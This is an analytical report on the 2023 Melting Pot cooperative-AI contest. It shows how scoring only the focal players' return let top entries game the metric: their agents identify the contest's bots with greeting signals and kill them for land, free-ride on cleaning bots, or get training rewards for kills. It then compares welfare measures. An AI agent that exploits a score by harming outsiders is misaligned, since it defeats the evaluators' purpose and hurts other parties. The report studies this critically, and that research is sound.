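In the prisoner's dilemma arena, players walk around collecting green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits another with a beam, both receive points according to what they carry:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
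| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

Each entry shows the points earned by the player named on the left. Players can cooperate partially. Everyone starts with one resource of each colour, so a player who picks up four green ones has five green and one red, and counts as five-sixths cooperative. After an encounter, both players sit out for 50 steps and return with their original two resources.

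Clean Up works as described earlier, and its apples grow fastest when two players clean at the same time.

Allelopathic Harvest is a game about agreeing on a berry colour. It has 348 plants, initially 116 each of red, green and blue, and players can recolour unripe berries. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with a probability of 0.000005 times the number of berries of its colour. This probability is 0.00058 with an even mix and three times as high, 0.00174, if all the plants have the same colour. A player gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. By default, eight players prefer red and eight green.

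Suppose the players eat every berry that ripens, and each eats the same number. With an even mix, a third of the berries are a player's favourite, so each berry is worth 4/3 points on average. With only red plants, three times as many berries ripen, so a player eats three berries for every one they would have eaten from the even mix. Those three are worth 6 points to a red-lover and 3 to a green-lover. Both do better, but the green-lovers would have preferred to agree on green. Replanting also takes time that a player could spend eating, so each player would rather leave it to the others.

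In Territory: Rooms, players claim walls by painting them. Paint takes 25 steps to dry, after which the wall earns its owner 0.01 points per step on average, or about ten points over 1,000 steps. Each player starts in its own room, so players can easily avoid conflict by staying there. But two hits with a beam permanently destroy a wall, and two hits on a player remove it for the rest of the episode, leaving its walls for anyone to claim. Agapiou and colleagues point out that one invasion can set off others, because an invader leaves its own room undefended.

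### Phases and scoring

The contest attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams, who competed for $10,000 in prizes. It had three phases.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes | Changes to the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | two submissions a day |
| Practice generalisation | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | allowed, for ten days |
| Final evaluation | all 51 held-out | 80 | none; teams chose up to three earlier submissions |

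During development, teams had the code for the public scenarios and knew how the bots behaved, whereas the 2021 protocol had kept such background players out of training. For the held-out scenarios, teams saw only their scores on 12, three in each game. The final test included these 12, so teams could tune their agents to nearly a quarter of it in advance. The other test scenarios were similar to the public ones but differed in, for example, the number and type of bots.

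The four games pay very different numbers of points, so the organisers had to put the returns on a common scale. According to the rules on AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, they used the results of earlier agents, called baselines, from *Melting Pot 2.0*:

scenario score = (F − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

If the worst baseline averages 20 points and the best averages 120, an entry that averages 70 scores 0.5 and one that averages 170 scores 1.5. Scores have no upper or lower limit. The organisers averaged the scenario scores within each substrate, then ranked the teams by the average of their four substrate scores.

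Each substrate therefore counted equally, however many scenarios it had. In the public set, Allelopathic Harvest had three scenarios and Clean Up had nine, so each Allelopathic Harvest scenario made up a twelfth of the final average and each Clean Up scenario a thirty-sixth. The same gain in return also raises a scenario's score more when the best and worst baselines are closer together. An extra 10 points raises the score by 1 if the baselines are 10 points apart, and by 0.1 if they are 100 points apart.

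A score of 1 means that an entry matched the best baseline, which was not always good. In the Clean Up scenario with three free-riding bots, Agapiou and colleagues found that even an agent trained on that scenario did no better than one that moved at random. The scaling changes the units of F and the weight of each scenario, but F still includes only the focal players, so it doesn't account for what happened to the bots.

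### The gap between the definition and the score

Trivedi and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of all N players' returns. With B for background per-capita return and n for the number of bots, it can be written as

w = Σ R_i = mF + nB

However, their formula for cooperative intelligence is the average of F over a set of scenarios and does not include B.

A change in behaviour therefore improves the score whenever F rises, but it improves welfare only if m times the change in F plus n times the change in B is positive. For example, if one visitor among seven bots that always cooperate switches from cooperating to defecting, it gets 5 points per encounter instead of 3, and the bot it meets gets 0 instead of 3. The score for that encounter rises by two-thirds even though the combined return falls from 6 to 5.

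The two formulas agree in universalization mode, because there are no bots and F is therefore the average over all players. But all 22 public scenarios of the contest were in resident or visitor mode.

The omission is built into the way Leibo and colleagues formalised the test. Since the bots' policies are fixed, one can average over what they will do and describe the test as a game with only m players. In a simplified form that ignores players' memories, the rule for how the world changes becomes

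T′(s′ | s, a_F) = Σ g(a_B | s) T(s′ | s, a_F, a_B)

T is the original probability that the world moves from state s to state s′, given the focal players' actions a_F and the bots' actions a_B. The sum runs over every combination of actions a_B the bots might take, and g is the probability of each combination. The focal players' rewards can be averaged in the same way.

This is a correct way to predict how many points the focal players will get, but it treats the bots as part of the environment and leaves out their rewards. In Territory: Rooms, that means treating a bot like a wall. Both disappear permanently after two hits, and losing either affects the score only if it changes what the focal players can collect.

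The score also can't distinguish helpful from harmful uses of the same skill. Suppose one agent uses its ability to commit to make an agreement that earns it and its partner 3 extra points each, while another uses that ability to make a threat that earns it 3 extra points and lowers its victim's score by 3. F rises by the same amount in both cases. A contest meant to promote differential progress needs to reward the first agent more than the second, which requires measuring B or examining the behaviour itself.

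### Could the choice of scenarios close the gap?

The organisers relied on the choice of scenarios to account for welfare. *Cooperative AI Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement for entrants, states that agents "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to achieve a high return. If that were true of every scenario, a high focal return would be good evidence of cooperation, and nobody would need to measure the bots' returns as well.

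Trivedi and colleagues describe a weaker condition. They limited the contest to scenarios where an agent can achieve its goals while promoting welfare. This doesn't rule out a harmful strategy that scores higher. The visitor among seven cooperators meets the condition because it can earn 3 points per encounter by cooperating, but it can earn 5 by defecting.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who organised a later contest for language-model agents, stated the stronger requirement explicitly in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They specify scenarios in which an agent does well "if (and only if)" it can take advantage of opportunities for mutual gain. A score based on focal return needs the "only if" condition.

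Several public scenarios of the 2023 contest did not meet that standard. One was the visit to unconditional cooperators, where constant defection earns the most, as Agapiou and colleagues had already noted in 2022. In a Clean Up scenario, two focal players visit five bots that clean as long as enough others do. Once cleaning has started, the bots sustain it among themselves, so the visitors can eat for the rest of the episode without helping.

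Some apparently selfish behaviour is harmless, though. In another Clean Up scenario, three focal players visit four bots that spend most of their time cleaning, whatever the visitors do. Agapiou and colleagues note that the visitors maximise total welfare by eating and never cleaning, since the bots rarely eat and extra cleaning would be wasted. Focal return and total welfare therefore favour the same behaviour here.

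Two of the Territory scenarios contain bots that do nothing. They claim no walls and earn no points, so an agent that kills them and paints their rooms raises its own return without lowering background return. Such scenarios may still encourage agents to attack, and an agent that has learned to attack could do the same to a neighbour that does earn points.

The organisers' assumption is better supported in scenarios where the bots retaliate. Suppose one visitor plays k encounters, spread evenly over seven bots that cooperate until somebody defects on them and then defect for the rest of the episode. A visitor that always defects gets 5 points from each bot once and 1 point in every later encounter, for a total of 35 + (k − 7) if k is at least 7. A visitor that always cooperates gets 3k. The two totals are equal at 14 encounters, and beyond that the cooperator scores higher. If the bots wait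 for a second defection before they retaliate, the totals are equal at 28 encounters.

An episode in this game lasts about 2,000 steps on average. Both players sit out for 50 steps after an encounter, and if it takes another 30 steps to gather resources and find a partner, a visitor has time for 25 encounters. Constant cooperation then earns 75 points. Constant defection earns 53 against the bots that retaliate at once, but 81 against those that tolerate one defection. These totals depend on assumptions about timing and treat choices as all-or-nothing when they are a matter of degree, but they show that defection can score higher than cooperation even against bots that retaliate.

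A defender of the contest could point out that an agent doesn't know which bots it will meet, but the agent can watch the other players before it chooses whether to cooperate. The uncertainty matters because defecting is the best policy only for a player who knows that the others won't retaliate, as Agapiou and colleagues note about the unconditional cooperators. An agent that had to choose one policy for all scenarios might do best to start by cooperating. In the scenario with the unconditional cooperators, though, so many bots collect green resources that these often run out, which Agapiou and colleagues say makes it fairly obvious that the others are not defecting. The shortage also makes it harder for a visitor to score well by cooperating. Entrants could read these notes and practise against the bots they describe before submitting anything.

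## What the top-scoring contest agents did to other players

Twenty-three teams took part in the contest's final evaluation in November 2023 and were ranked by their best submissions. Most submissions played 80 episodes per scenario, but eight weaker ones played only 20 (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the high score*). Eight teams scored above 1, which means they beat the best baseline on average.

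A team called Marlshmallows came first. It wrote a separate program by hand for each of the four games instead of training its agents.

Entrants were told on the contest's AIcrowd page that "success requires demonstrating true cooperative intelligence". After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues watched videos of the twelve highest-ranked entries and compared the returns of the focal players (the agents under test) with those of the bots. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and the problem was particularly severe in hand-written entries.

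The bots can earn a low return without being attacked, because a skilled player that quickly paints unclaimed walls or eats ripe berries also leaves less for the others. Trivedi and colleagues describe a pattern across a dozen teams but don't compare it with how the same bots fare beside a harmless partner. The videos and the teams' own accounts of what they built are better evidence. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* contains such accounts for five of the leading entries.

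### Telling friend from foe in Territory: Rooms

The clearest case comes from Territory: Rooms, where players earn points from walls they have painted. Trivedi and colleagues published three stills from one episode. Two focal players and a bot are alive in the first, a focal player is about to kill the bot in the second, and the two focal players share the land in the third. Trivedi and colleagues call this in-group coordination, meaning that focal players recognise one another and act jointly, and classify the result as anti-social.

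They don't name the entry in the stills. The winning team's rules for this game would produce such an episode, though, and they work as follows:

1. At the start, each focal player turns on the spot and fires its paint beam in a fixed sequence. It treats any neighbour that doesn't do the same as a bot.
2. It goes to the nearest wall that is unclaimed or belongs to a bot, paints it, and moves on to the next.
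3. It continues until a bot enters the room or until step 70, when it starts breaking through walls to reach unclaimed and bot-owned walls elsewhere.
4. When it can reach a bot, it tries to get the bot within range of its weapon. It keeps out of the bot's line of fire and takes advantage of the delay after the bot has fired. If it is hurt, or has just fired, it retreats as far as it can from every bot in view.

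A focal player can usually see only four of the eight others at the start, so the team added a greeting for later encounters. When two players first see each other, each must fire its paint beam once to show that it is focal. Because a bot might fire paint by chance, the agents also count each player's paint shots. A focal player has at most eight others to greet, so anyone who fires paint more than eight times must be a bot.

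None of this broke the rules. The contest banned messages between agents but let them signal through actions that others could see. The bots couldn't copy the greeting, because the organisers had finished training them beforehand.

The stills show three players, but more may have taken part. Territory: Rooms normally has nine, and Trivedi and colleagues refer to the victim as "the only background agent". If the scenario had the usual number, the other eight players were focal and six of them were outside the picture. Each focal player would then gain less from the killing than in a three-player game, though the bot would still lose all its walls. Suppose that each of the nine players holds ten walls. If the eight focal players kill the bot and repaint its walls, they have 90 walls, or 11.25 each, and their score rises by an eighth, compared with a half in the three-player case. If they destroy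 two walls on the way in, they end up with 11 each, a gain of a tenth.

A lone visitor has a much stronger incentive to kill a neighbour. If it then holds both rooms, its score doubles, because it has no other focal players to share the gain with.

Attacking another focal player, by contrast, doesn't raise the average over focal players. It only moves walls from one to another, and every wall destroyed in the fight lowers the average. An agent that attacks everyone therefore does badly whenever focal players are in the majority. To gain the most from aggression, it has to recognise other focal players and avoid attacking them.

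Another team, rookie, reasoned the same way. It thought players in this game should be "extremely aggressive", since nobody comes back after dying and a single survivor can hold a lot of land. But it noted that focal players would suffer heavily if they attacked each other. Its agents began by painting only the middle of the wall on each of their four sides, and used that pattern to identify each other before encroaching on other players' territory.

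The amount of harm these rules did is less clear. In the four public scenarios for this game, every bot was either an aggressor that invades its neighbours or an idle player that claims nothing. Killing an aggressor can be self-defence, and an idle bot has no points to lose. The public scenarios never tested whether an agent would spare a peaceful neighbour who was earning points, so a team that tuned its agents on them had no reason to treat such neighbours differently. The held-out scenarios varied the number and type of bots, but Trivedi and colleagues don't specify which type was killed in the stills. If it was an idle bot, the episode shows an agent willing to kill outsiders, but the victim's return would have been zero anyway.

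### Lining up in Clean Up

The evaluators filled the focal seats at random, so entrants couldn't set a division of labour in advance. In Clean Up, two teams instead gave every agent the same program, which chose the agent's job based on its position.

Marlshmallows' agents walk to the west wall and stand side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others become full-time apple pickers. A cleaner leaves for the orchard if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has seen enough other players in the water during that time. The first cleaner leaves after seeing two others and the second after seeing three. Cleaners in the orchard return to the river after seeing no apples for three steps. Agents that didn't reach the wall in time also become cleaners and leave under the same conditions as the first cleaner.

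The team monkey_king used a similar line-up, which its agents complete by step 30. They then choose their roles according to how many of them have arrived:

| Focal players in the line | Always clean | Clean only when needed | Always eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 | the rest |

Trivedi and colleagues analyse an episode in which the bots start cleaning once a focal player does. The focal players line up to recognise one another, get the bots to start cleaning, and then eat apples all the time, exploiting the bots' willingness to reciprocate. This was especially easy in the public scenario where five bots keep one another cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues had written in 2022 that focal players there could "safely free-ride".

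Yet the contest's organisers write that the coordination does not necessarily lead to an anti-social outcome, and there are good reasons for this caution. The river stays clean, so the total number of apples need not fall, and the bots can still eat some of them. The coordination changes who does the work and who gets most of the crop. The line-up can also help outsiders. In a public scenario where three bots never clean, the four focal players have to do all the cleaning. A quick way to assign cleaners keeps apples growing for everyone, including the three free-riders.

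Recognising fellow focal players is therefore a dual-use skill of the kind that concerned the organisers. Marlshmallows used it to decide who cleans a shared river in one game and whom to kill in another, and the score rewarded both uses.

### Cooperating with insiders and defecting on outsiders

The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma arena, where it is possible to work out the incentive exactly. With the contest's payoffs, and with players who cooperate or defect completely, three policies give these results per encounter:

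| Policy | Two focal players meet | A focal player meets a cooperating bot |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate with everyone | 3 each | 3 for the focal player, 3 for the bot |
| defect on everyone | 1 each | 5 for the focal player, 0 for the bot |
| cooperate with focal players only | 3 each | 5 for the focal player, 0 for the bot |

The policy in the last row is at least as good for the focal players as either of the others in both situations. Many of the bots retaliate, so defection may not increase the focal players' reward over a whole episode. When it does, discrimination increases their reward more than defecting on everyone does.

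MeltingTeam believed the "ideal strategy" was to cooperate with the focal population and defect on the background population. Rookie wanted its agents to cooperate with each other, but to cooperate only weakly with everybody else, or even defect strongly against them. Neither team managed this, because players in this game can't easily tell from the image who is focal.

Rookie settled for a workaround in which each agent starts as either a pure cooperator or a pure defector and collects only the matching resources. Defectors are not allowed to start encounters, which reduces the risk of one focal player exploiting another.

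MeltingTeam instead trained its agents purely to cooperate. It had found that cooperators generally earned a higher average focal return than defectors, so during training it replaced the game's payoffs with a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for any other outcome. This is the best evidence in the appendix that the contest's score could encourage cooperation. But the team cooperated with the bots only because it couldn't identify them, and it described recognising other players as interesting future work. A team that could identify the bots would have had a reason to stop cooperating with them.

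Marlshmallows' agents treat all players alike in this game. They prefer the red resources that stand for defection, take green ones only when they see no red, and seek an encounter once they have at least two of either colour. An agent that picks up two red resources has three red and one green, including the pair it started with, so its strategy is three-quarters defection. When two such agents meet, they get about 1.69 points each, whereas they would have got about 2.69 each if they had picked up green instead. Trivedi and colleagues estimated the abilities of eight entries from their scores, and the overall winner had the lowest estimate for this game. The score therefore does discourage indiscriminate defection, at least in scenarios with many focal players, because the defection lowers their own scores.

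Defection against the bots can also do harm beyond the encounter. Trivedi and colleagues write that the retaliating bots, once provoked, defect "in all future interactions". Taken literally, that includes encounters with other bots. If a visitor defects on a bot that has no tolerance for defection, that bot will defect on the next bot it meets, which will retaliate in turn. Bots that used to score 3 points each when they met can end up scoring 1. The visitor's own score falls only if the bots also defect on the visitor.

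### Learned entries and their training rewards

Like the hand-written programs, the team Tess-v1's agents attacked other players. The team trained them with reinforcement learning, using rewards it designed for each game. In Territory: Rooms, the agents received 0.75 for capturing a wall and 1 for killing another player, and lost 0.05 for destroying a wall. The game itself gives no reward for a kill. Tess-v1 ran four copies of the game during training, and in three of them a single agent explored the map while the other players did nothing, so the agents mostly practised against defenceless targets.

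MeltingTeam, which trained pure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, also rewarded its Territory agents for hitting other players. Training began with one learner among idle players, then moved to two learners, and finally to three or four. The team penalised agents for using their beams or being hit, hoping to teach them to defend themselves. These penalties led the agents to destroy fewer walls.

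Attacks in Allelopathic Harvest, the game about agreeing on a berry colour, are harder to judge. Tess-v1 at first gave its agents 1 point for eliminating a player that planted any colour other than red, and took away 0.1 for eliminating one that planted red. The agents valued attacking too highly, so the team reduced the reward to 0.5 and raised the reward for eating. Marlshmallows and monkey_king wrote comparable rules by hand, which make their agents plant red and attack players of a rival colour. These agents choose their targets by colour, whether or not the targets belong to the same entry.

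Such attacks may work as sanctions, since agreement on red can leave even players who prefer green better off. But in one of the public scenarios, the focal players join bots that have already agreed on green. An agent that turns a green plant red in this scenario makes that plant ripen more slowly while there are fewer red plants than green ones, and it attacks players who are upholding a convention that works. A rule that can protect the group's welfare in other scenarios can therefore damage it in this one.

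The five entries show how much the behaviour varied within a single submission:

| Team | Method | Territory: Rooms | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | hand-written rules | identifies and attacks bots | prefers defection against everyone |
| monkey_king | hand-written rules | defends its room, later invades others | seeks cooperation, defects after repeated defections |
| rookie | learning combined with fixed rules | identifies outsiders and takes their land | each agent is a pure cooperator or a pure defector |
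| Tess-v1 | learning with extra rewards | training reward for kills | training reward for cooperating |
| MeltingTeam | learning with extra rewards | training reward for hitting others | training reward only for mutual cooperation |

Tess-v1 trained agents to kill other players in one game and agents to cooperate in another. In Clean Up, it rewarded agents that had recently cleaned whenever any agent ate an apple. The teams generally did what they thought would score well in each game, which only sometimes meant harming the bots.

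Monkey_king's agents shift gradually from defence to attack in Territory. For the first 35 steps, each agent paints only its own room. It then guards the room until step 100, repainting walls that a neighbour has taken and shooting anyone who breaks in. After that, it starts to claim unoccupied walls next door. From step 200 on, if it sees that most walls in the room above are unclaimed, it breaks in, attacks whoever is there and paints the room. Such a room most likely belongs to an idle bot or to nobody, so this rule does less damage than one that targets every bot within reach.

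### Why hand-written agents exploited the score more

Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and they hadn't planned for hand-written agents. The contest page asked for reinforcement learning, but the organisers didn't restrict how entrants trained their agents.

A programmer who reads the rules knows that there are two kinds of player and that only one of them counts. Adding a greeting takes a few lines of code. A learning agent has to discover all this from its rewards, which is difficult if it trains only with copies of itself, because there are no outsiders and an attack only moves points around within the group. A greeting also takes time and has no value until the other agents respond to it, so greeting and responding would have to develop together.

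Some entrants' experiences support this explanation. Tess-v1 found that when its agents trained only with each other in Allelopathic Harvest, they soon all planted red and unlearned attacking players who didn't. The team had to add players that acted at random to keep the attacks going. MeltingTeam knew which strategy it wanted in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't try to train it. Rookie's agents did tell friend from foe, but they combined neural networks with fixed strategies the team designed.

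Rookie's training method also shows that cooperation within a team does not protect outsiders. The method trains agents to increase the sum of their individual rewards. If that sum covers only the focal players, it equals the contest score multiplied by the number of focal players, and even agents that cooperate perfectly to increase it have no incentive to avoid harming the bots.

Trivedi and colleagues also attribute the success of the hand-written entries to their developers' ability to watch an agent play, find a weakness and correct the rule responsible. The games were simple enough for this to work, and more complicated ones might have favoured trained agents. Some of the difference in the bots' returns may therefore reflect skill, since a more capable agent takes more from the bots whether or not it sets out to harm them. The comparison includes only a few hand-written entries, and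 monkey_king's conditional cooperators show that such programs need not be hostile.

### Whether the ranking was reliable

A few extreme episodes can make an average misleading. Suppose an agent scores 1 in six episodes, 0 in one and 10 in another. Its mean is 2, although it scores above 1 only once. The interquartile mean avoids this by dropping the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters of the episodes and averaging the rest, which gives 1 here.

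When the organisers ranked the teams by the interquartile mean, the order stayed the same but the scores were much closer together. Unusual episodes therefore explain part of the gaps between teams, but not their order. The confidence intervals around the original scores also overlapped very little. The contest thus measured focal return reliably, but it did not measure what happened to the other players, and running more episodes would not have fixed that.

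Neither check addresses how the organisers combined the four games. The top two teams did extremely well in a few games and very badly in others. Scores had no upper limit, so a team with 3 in two games and 0 in the other two would average 1.5 and beat a team with 1.2 in all four. An entry can specialise this way consistently across episodes, in which case dropping outliers won't affect its lead.

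### The organisers' three lessons

Trivedi and colleagues concluded from the contest that hand-written policies had "overfitted" to the focal objective more than learned ones had. Here, overfitting means that agents did well on the score the organisers had chosen but poorly on the goal behind it, whereas the term usually describes a model that does well on the data it was tuned on but poorly on new data. Banning hand-written policies would remove the worst offenders, but Tess-v1's rewards for killing suggest that entrants would still write the same aims into training.

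Another lesson was that ranking entries by their scores in each game would have stopped teams from winning by excelling in only a few games. The organisers suspected that the final scenarios had been too similar to the public ones, and they recommended more variety. These changes would favour all-round ability, but they would not by themselves protect the bots, because an entry that successfully exploited outsiders in all four games would still come first.

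The organisers thought that using multiple social welfare metrics "would have better prevented anti-social behaviors" and would have matched their aim of differential progress more closely. They don't specify which metrics to use or how to combine them, but they single out the bots' average return in their closing discussion. Melting Pot's designers proposed this as a secondary measure in 2021.

The lesson is a judgment in hindsight that the organisers didn't test. They published charts of the bots' returns in each game for the top twelve teams, but did not re-rank the entries by any welfare measure. No later re-ranking appears to have been published either. Tešić and colleagues re-analysed the entries in 2025 using only focal scores, and found that the top ones did best in scenarios that made no particular demand on prosocial abilities.

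Re-ranking the existing entries would show which ones scored well and also treated the bots decently. Marlshmallows' code is public, so researchers could at least rerun the winning agent and record every player's return. But the teams built their agents to do well on the original score. With a different score, MeltingTeam might not have considered defection against outsiders ideal, or Marlshmallows might have found a loophole in the new measures. To learn whether several welfare measures would have prevented the harm, organisers would have to announce them before entrants start work.

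## Which welfare measure detects which harm

An invented example shows what several welfare measures would have registered in the contest. Three players, A, B and C, each start with a plot of land that earns 30 points per episode. A and B are focal, meaning they belong to the entry under test, and C is a bot that the evaluators supply. The table lists seven ways an episode could go. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, as in the 2017 commons study.

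| Outcome | Returns of A, B, C | Focal return | Background return | Sum | Product | Minimum | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 27,000 | 30 | 1 |
| Seizure without waste | 45, 45, 0 | 45 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Seizure with waste | 40, 40, 0 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Seizure by more productive owners | 50, 50, 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
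| Unchecked aggressor (C attacks) | 10, 10, 60 | 10 | 60 | 80 | 6,000 | 10 | 0.58 |
| Defence against the aggressor | 40, 40, 5 | 40 | 5 | 85 | 8,000 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Equal poverty | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |

### Seizing a neighbour's land

If A and B kill C and divide its plot without damaging it, focal return rises from 30 to 45 and the sum stays at 90. Trivedi and colleagues defined social welfare as the sum, so by the contest's definition the killing does not reduce social welfare. The other four measures detect the killing, because background return, the product and the minimum fall to 0 and equality falls from 1 to 2/3.

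Fights usually destroy something, and Agapiou and colleagues warn of "deadweight loss on everyone" if an invasion in Territory: Rooms sets off a wider conflict. In the land game, a fight that destroys 10 points' worth of land lowers the sum to 80. The drop reflects the 10 points destroyed, but not the other 20 that C lost to A and B.

If A and B farm the land better than C did, they might get 50 each, raising the sum to 100. An evaluator who used only the sum would then rank the killing above peace. Similarly, efficiency in Perolat and colleagues' commons game recovered as the agents learned to remove their rivals.

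*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports a more extreme split in a seven-player version of that game. Agents that learned only from their own reward collected a total of 211 points. When the researchers added the other players' rewards to each agent's training signal, the total tripled to 657, but one agent took about 560 of those points. The poorest agent's return fell from 28 to 0.6, and Nash welfare, which the paper calculates as a kind of geometric mean, fell from 30 to 6. An evaluator who saw only the total would have judged the change a large improvement.

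Under the sum, any increase in total production can make up for ruining a player, but under the product or the minimum no increase can, because C's 0 makes both 0. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the generalised Gini welfare function, under which a large enough increase can. It sorts the players from worst-off to best-off and takes a weighted average in which a worse-off player never has a smaller weight than a better-off one. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, peace scores 30 and the productive seizure scores 0 + 50/3 + 50/6 = 25. A and B would each have to earn more than 60 for the seizure to score higher than peace. The evaluator has to choose the weights, much as they have to choose the exponent p of the power mean.

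In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from six kinds of two-player game, three common welfare functions (the sum, the product and the minimum) identify the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios, and the main results use only the sum. They disagree only in Chicken, where the sum often ties mutual cooperation with an outcome in which one player gives way. The tie at 90 between peace and seizure without waste is similar.

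Agreement on the best outcome is also less useful in a contest, where most entries fall short of it and the evaluator still has to rank them. All three functions rank peace above both the unchecked aggressor and defence, but they differ on which of those two is better.

### When defence looks like harm

Now suppose that C is the aggressor. If A and B don't resist, C takes most of their land and some of it is ruined, which leaves returns of (10, 10, 60). If they fight back, the returns are (40, 40, 5). Defence raises the sum from 80 to 85, the product from 6,000 to 8,000 and equality from 0.58 to 0.73.

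Background return falls from 60 to 5, so an evaluator who judged entries by background return alone would prefer agents that let themselves be robbed. The minimum return also falls, from 10 to 5, because the aggressor is now the worst-off player.

This would have been a practical problem in the contest. Agapiou and colleagues write that when an aggressive bot visits Territory: Rooms, the focal players "should defend themselves against invasion". Background return could have penalised this defence in the two public scenarios with aggressors. In the other two, the bots were idle and earned nothing anyway, so a low background return would not have been good evidence of an unprovoked attack in any of the four.

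The product is a better guide here, but only if the aggressor keeps enough points. With A and B at 40 each, the product exceeds 6,000, its value when nobody resisted, only if C ends with more than 3.75 points. Suppose A and B stop the attack sooner and the returns are (42, 42, 1). The sum is still 85, but the product falls to 1,764, so an entry would score worse for defending itself quickly than for not resisting. The generalised Gini function with the weights above avoids this problem in the example. It gives 18.3 for the unchecked aggressor, 22.5 for the slower defence and 21.5 for the quicker one.

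### One victim in a large group

Allelopathic Harvest has sixteen players. Suppose each would earn 30 points, but fifteen of them take all of the sixteenth player's points and end up with 32 each. The minimum score falls from 30 to 0, while equality falls only from 1 to 0.94.

When k of N players have nothing and the rest have equal returns, the equality formula reduces to

E = 1 − k/N

The effect of a single victim therefore shrinks as the group grows:

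| Game | Players | Equality with one player at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented land game | 3 | 0.67 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.86 |
| Prisoner's dilemma arena | 8 | 0.88 |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | 0.89 |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | 0.94 |

An evaluator could easily mistake an equality score of 0.94 for ordinary variation. A group of sixteen in which half the players earn 26.25 points and half earn 33.75 has exactly the same score as the group with the ruined player. The rescaled formula that Wei and colleagues use barely helps, since it gives 0.93 for one victim in sixteen.

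Background return also dilutes harm to a single bot, but by the number of bots rather than the number of players. In one public scenario of Allelopathic Harvest, four focal players visit twelve bots. If they reduce one bot's return to zero and leave the others at 30, background return falls by only 8%, to 27.5. In another scenario, two bots visit fourteen focal players, and the same harm to one bot would halve background return. An evaluator could avoid the dilution by also recording the lowest return among the bots.

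Halving one player's return halves the product of all players' returns in a group of any size, but these products aren't comparable between groups of different sizes. Taking the Nth root, where N is the number of players, makes them comparable but also makes the score less sensitive to one player's loss in larger groups. Halving one return then lowers the score by 21% among three players and by 4% among sixteen.

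The minimum doesn't dilute one victim's loss across the group, but it also doesn't show how many victims there are. If the focal players reduce a second bot's return to 0 after the first, the minimum stays at 0, while equality falls again.

### Players who would score nothing anyway

The minimum and the product are most sensitive to the worst-off player, who may not have been harmed by anyone. Suppose C never uses its plot. If A and B leave the plot alone, the returns are (30, 30, 0). If they farm it as well, the returns are (45, 45, 0), the same as after the seizure without waste, even though C has lost nothing.

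Here the product and the minimum are 0 before A and B do anything, so they can't detect any later harm. If a fourth player, D, earns 30 and A and B rob D, the returns change from (30, 30, 0, 30) to (45, 45, 0, 0). The product and the minimum stay at 0 and the sum stays at 90. Of the four group measures, only equality detects the robbery, falling from 0.75 to 0.5.

A single incompetent player can also make the minimum return 0. If one focal agent gets stuck in a corner and earns nothing in every episode, the minimum stays at 0 however well the other agents treat the bots. This is a reason to calculate the minimum separately for the focal players and the bots.

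### Equal poverty and unequal work

Equality is 1 in the equal-poverty row of the table, just as it is in peace, but the other measures are lower than in peace. The product is less reliable for detecting this shortfall when an evaluator has to choose among flawed outcomes, because it can be higher for a small total shared evenly than for a large total shared unevenly.

Mohamed and colleagues had this problem when they chose training settings by Nash welfare. In Commons Harvest, their version of the commons game, several of the selected settings equalised returns by keeping the total at the level of purely selfish agents, between 209 and 214 points. They call this "the failure mode of the metric" and report the total, Nash welfare and the lowest return side by side.

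Agents can also earn equal returns while doing unequal work, which is why Wei and colleagues measured labour separately. In Clean Up, however, measures of return often detect unequal work indirectly. Mohamed and colleagues found that in their highest-producing groups of five, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and at least one of them ate nothing. Those groups collected 1,530 apples, but their Nash welfare was 70. In the most equal groups, which collected 1,353 apples, the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning (an even split would be 40%), and Nash welfare was 270. Returns alone showed that something was wrong in the highest-producing groups, because the cleaners there had no time to eat or no apples within reach.

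### Negative returns and zero-sum games

When some returns are negative, harming another player can raise the product of the players' returns. For example, if returns are (30, 30, −10), lowering the second player's return to −10 raises the product from −9,000 to 3,000. This could happen in Allelopathic Harvest, where a player that takes two hits within 50 steps loses 10 points.

The usual remedy is to shift the returns so that none is negative, as Xu and colleagues do. *GT-HarmBench* shifts each player's payoffs separately, based on that player's lowest payoff. The size of the shift matters, as the game Escape Room shows. Five agents are locked in a room for at most five steps. An agent loses 1 point each time it pulls a lever, and if at least three agents pull it in the same step, every agent at the door gets 10 points. The group does best when three agents pull once and two escape, which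 gives returns of (10, 10, −1, −1, −1) and a total of 17. If nobody pulls, everyone gets 0.

An agent that pulls without success at every step loses 5 points, so 5 is a natural shift, and Mohamed and colleagues use it. The plain product is then 15 × 15 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 14,400 for the escape and 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 for doing nothing. An evaluator who looked only at the returns that occurred might add 1 instead, which gives 0 for the escape and 1 for doing nothing. The minimum also ranks doing nothing first, since 0 is higher than −1, so in this game it would penalise the sacrifice that the group needs.

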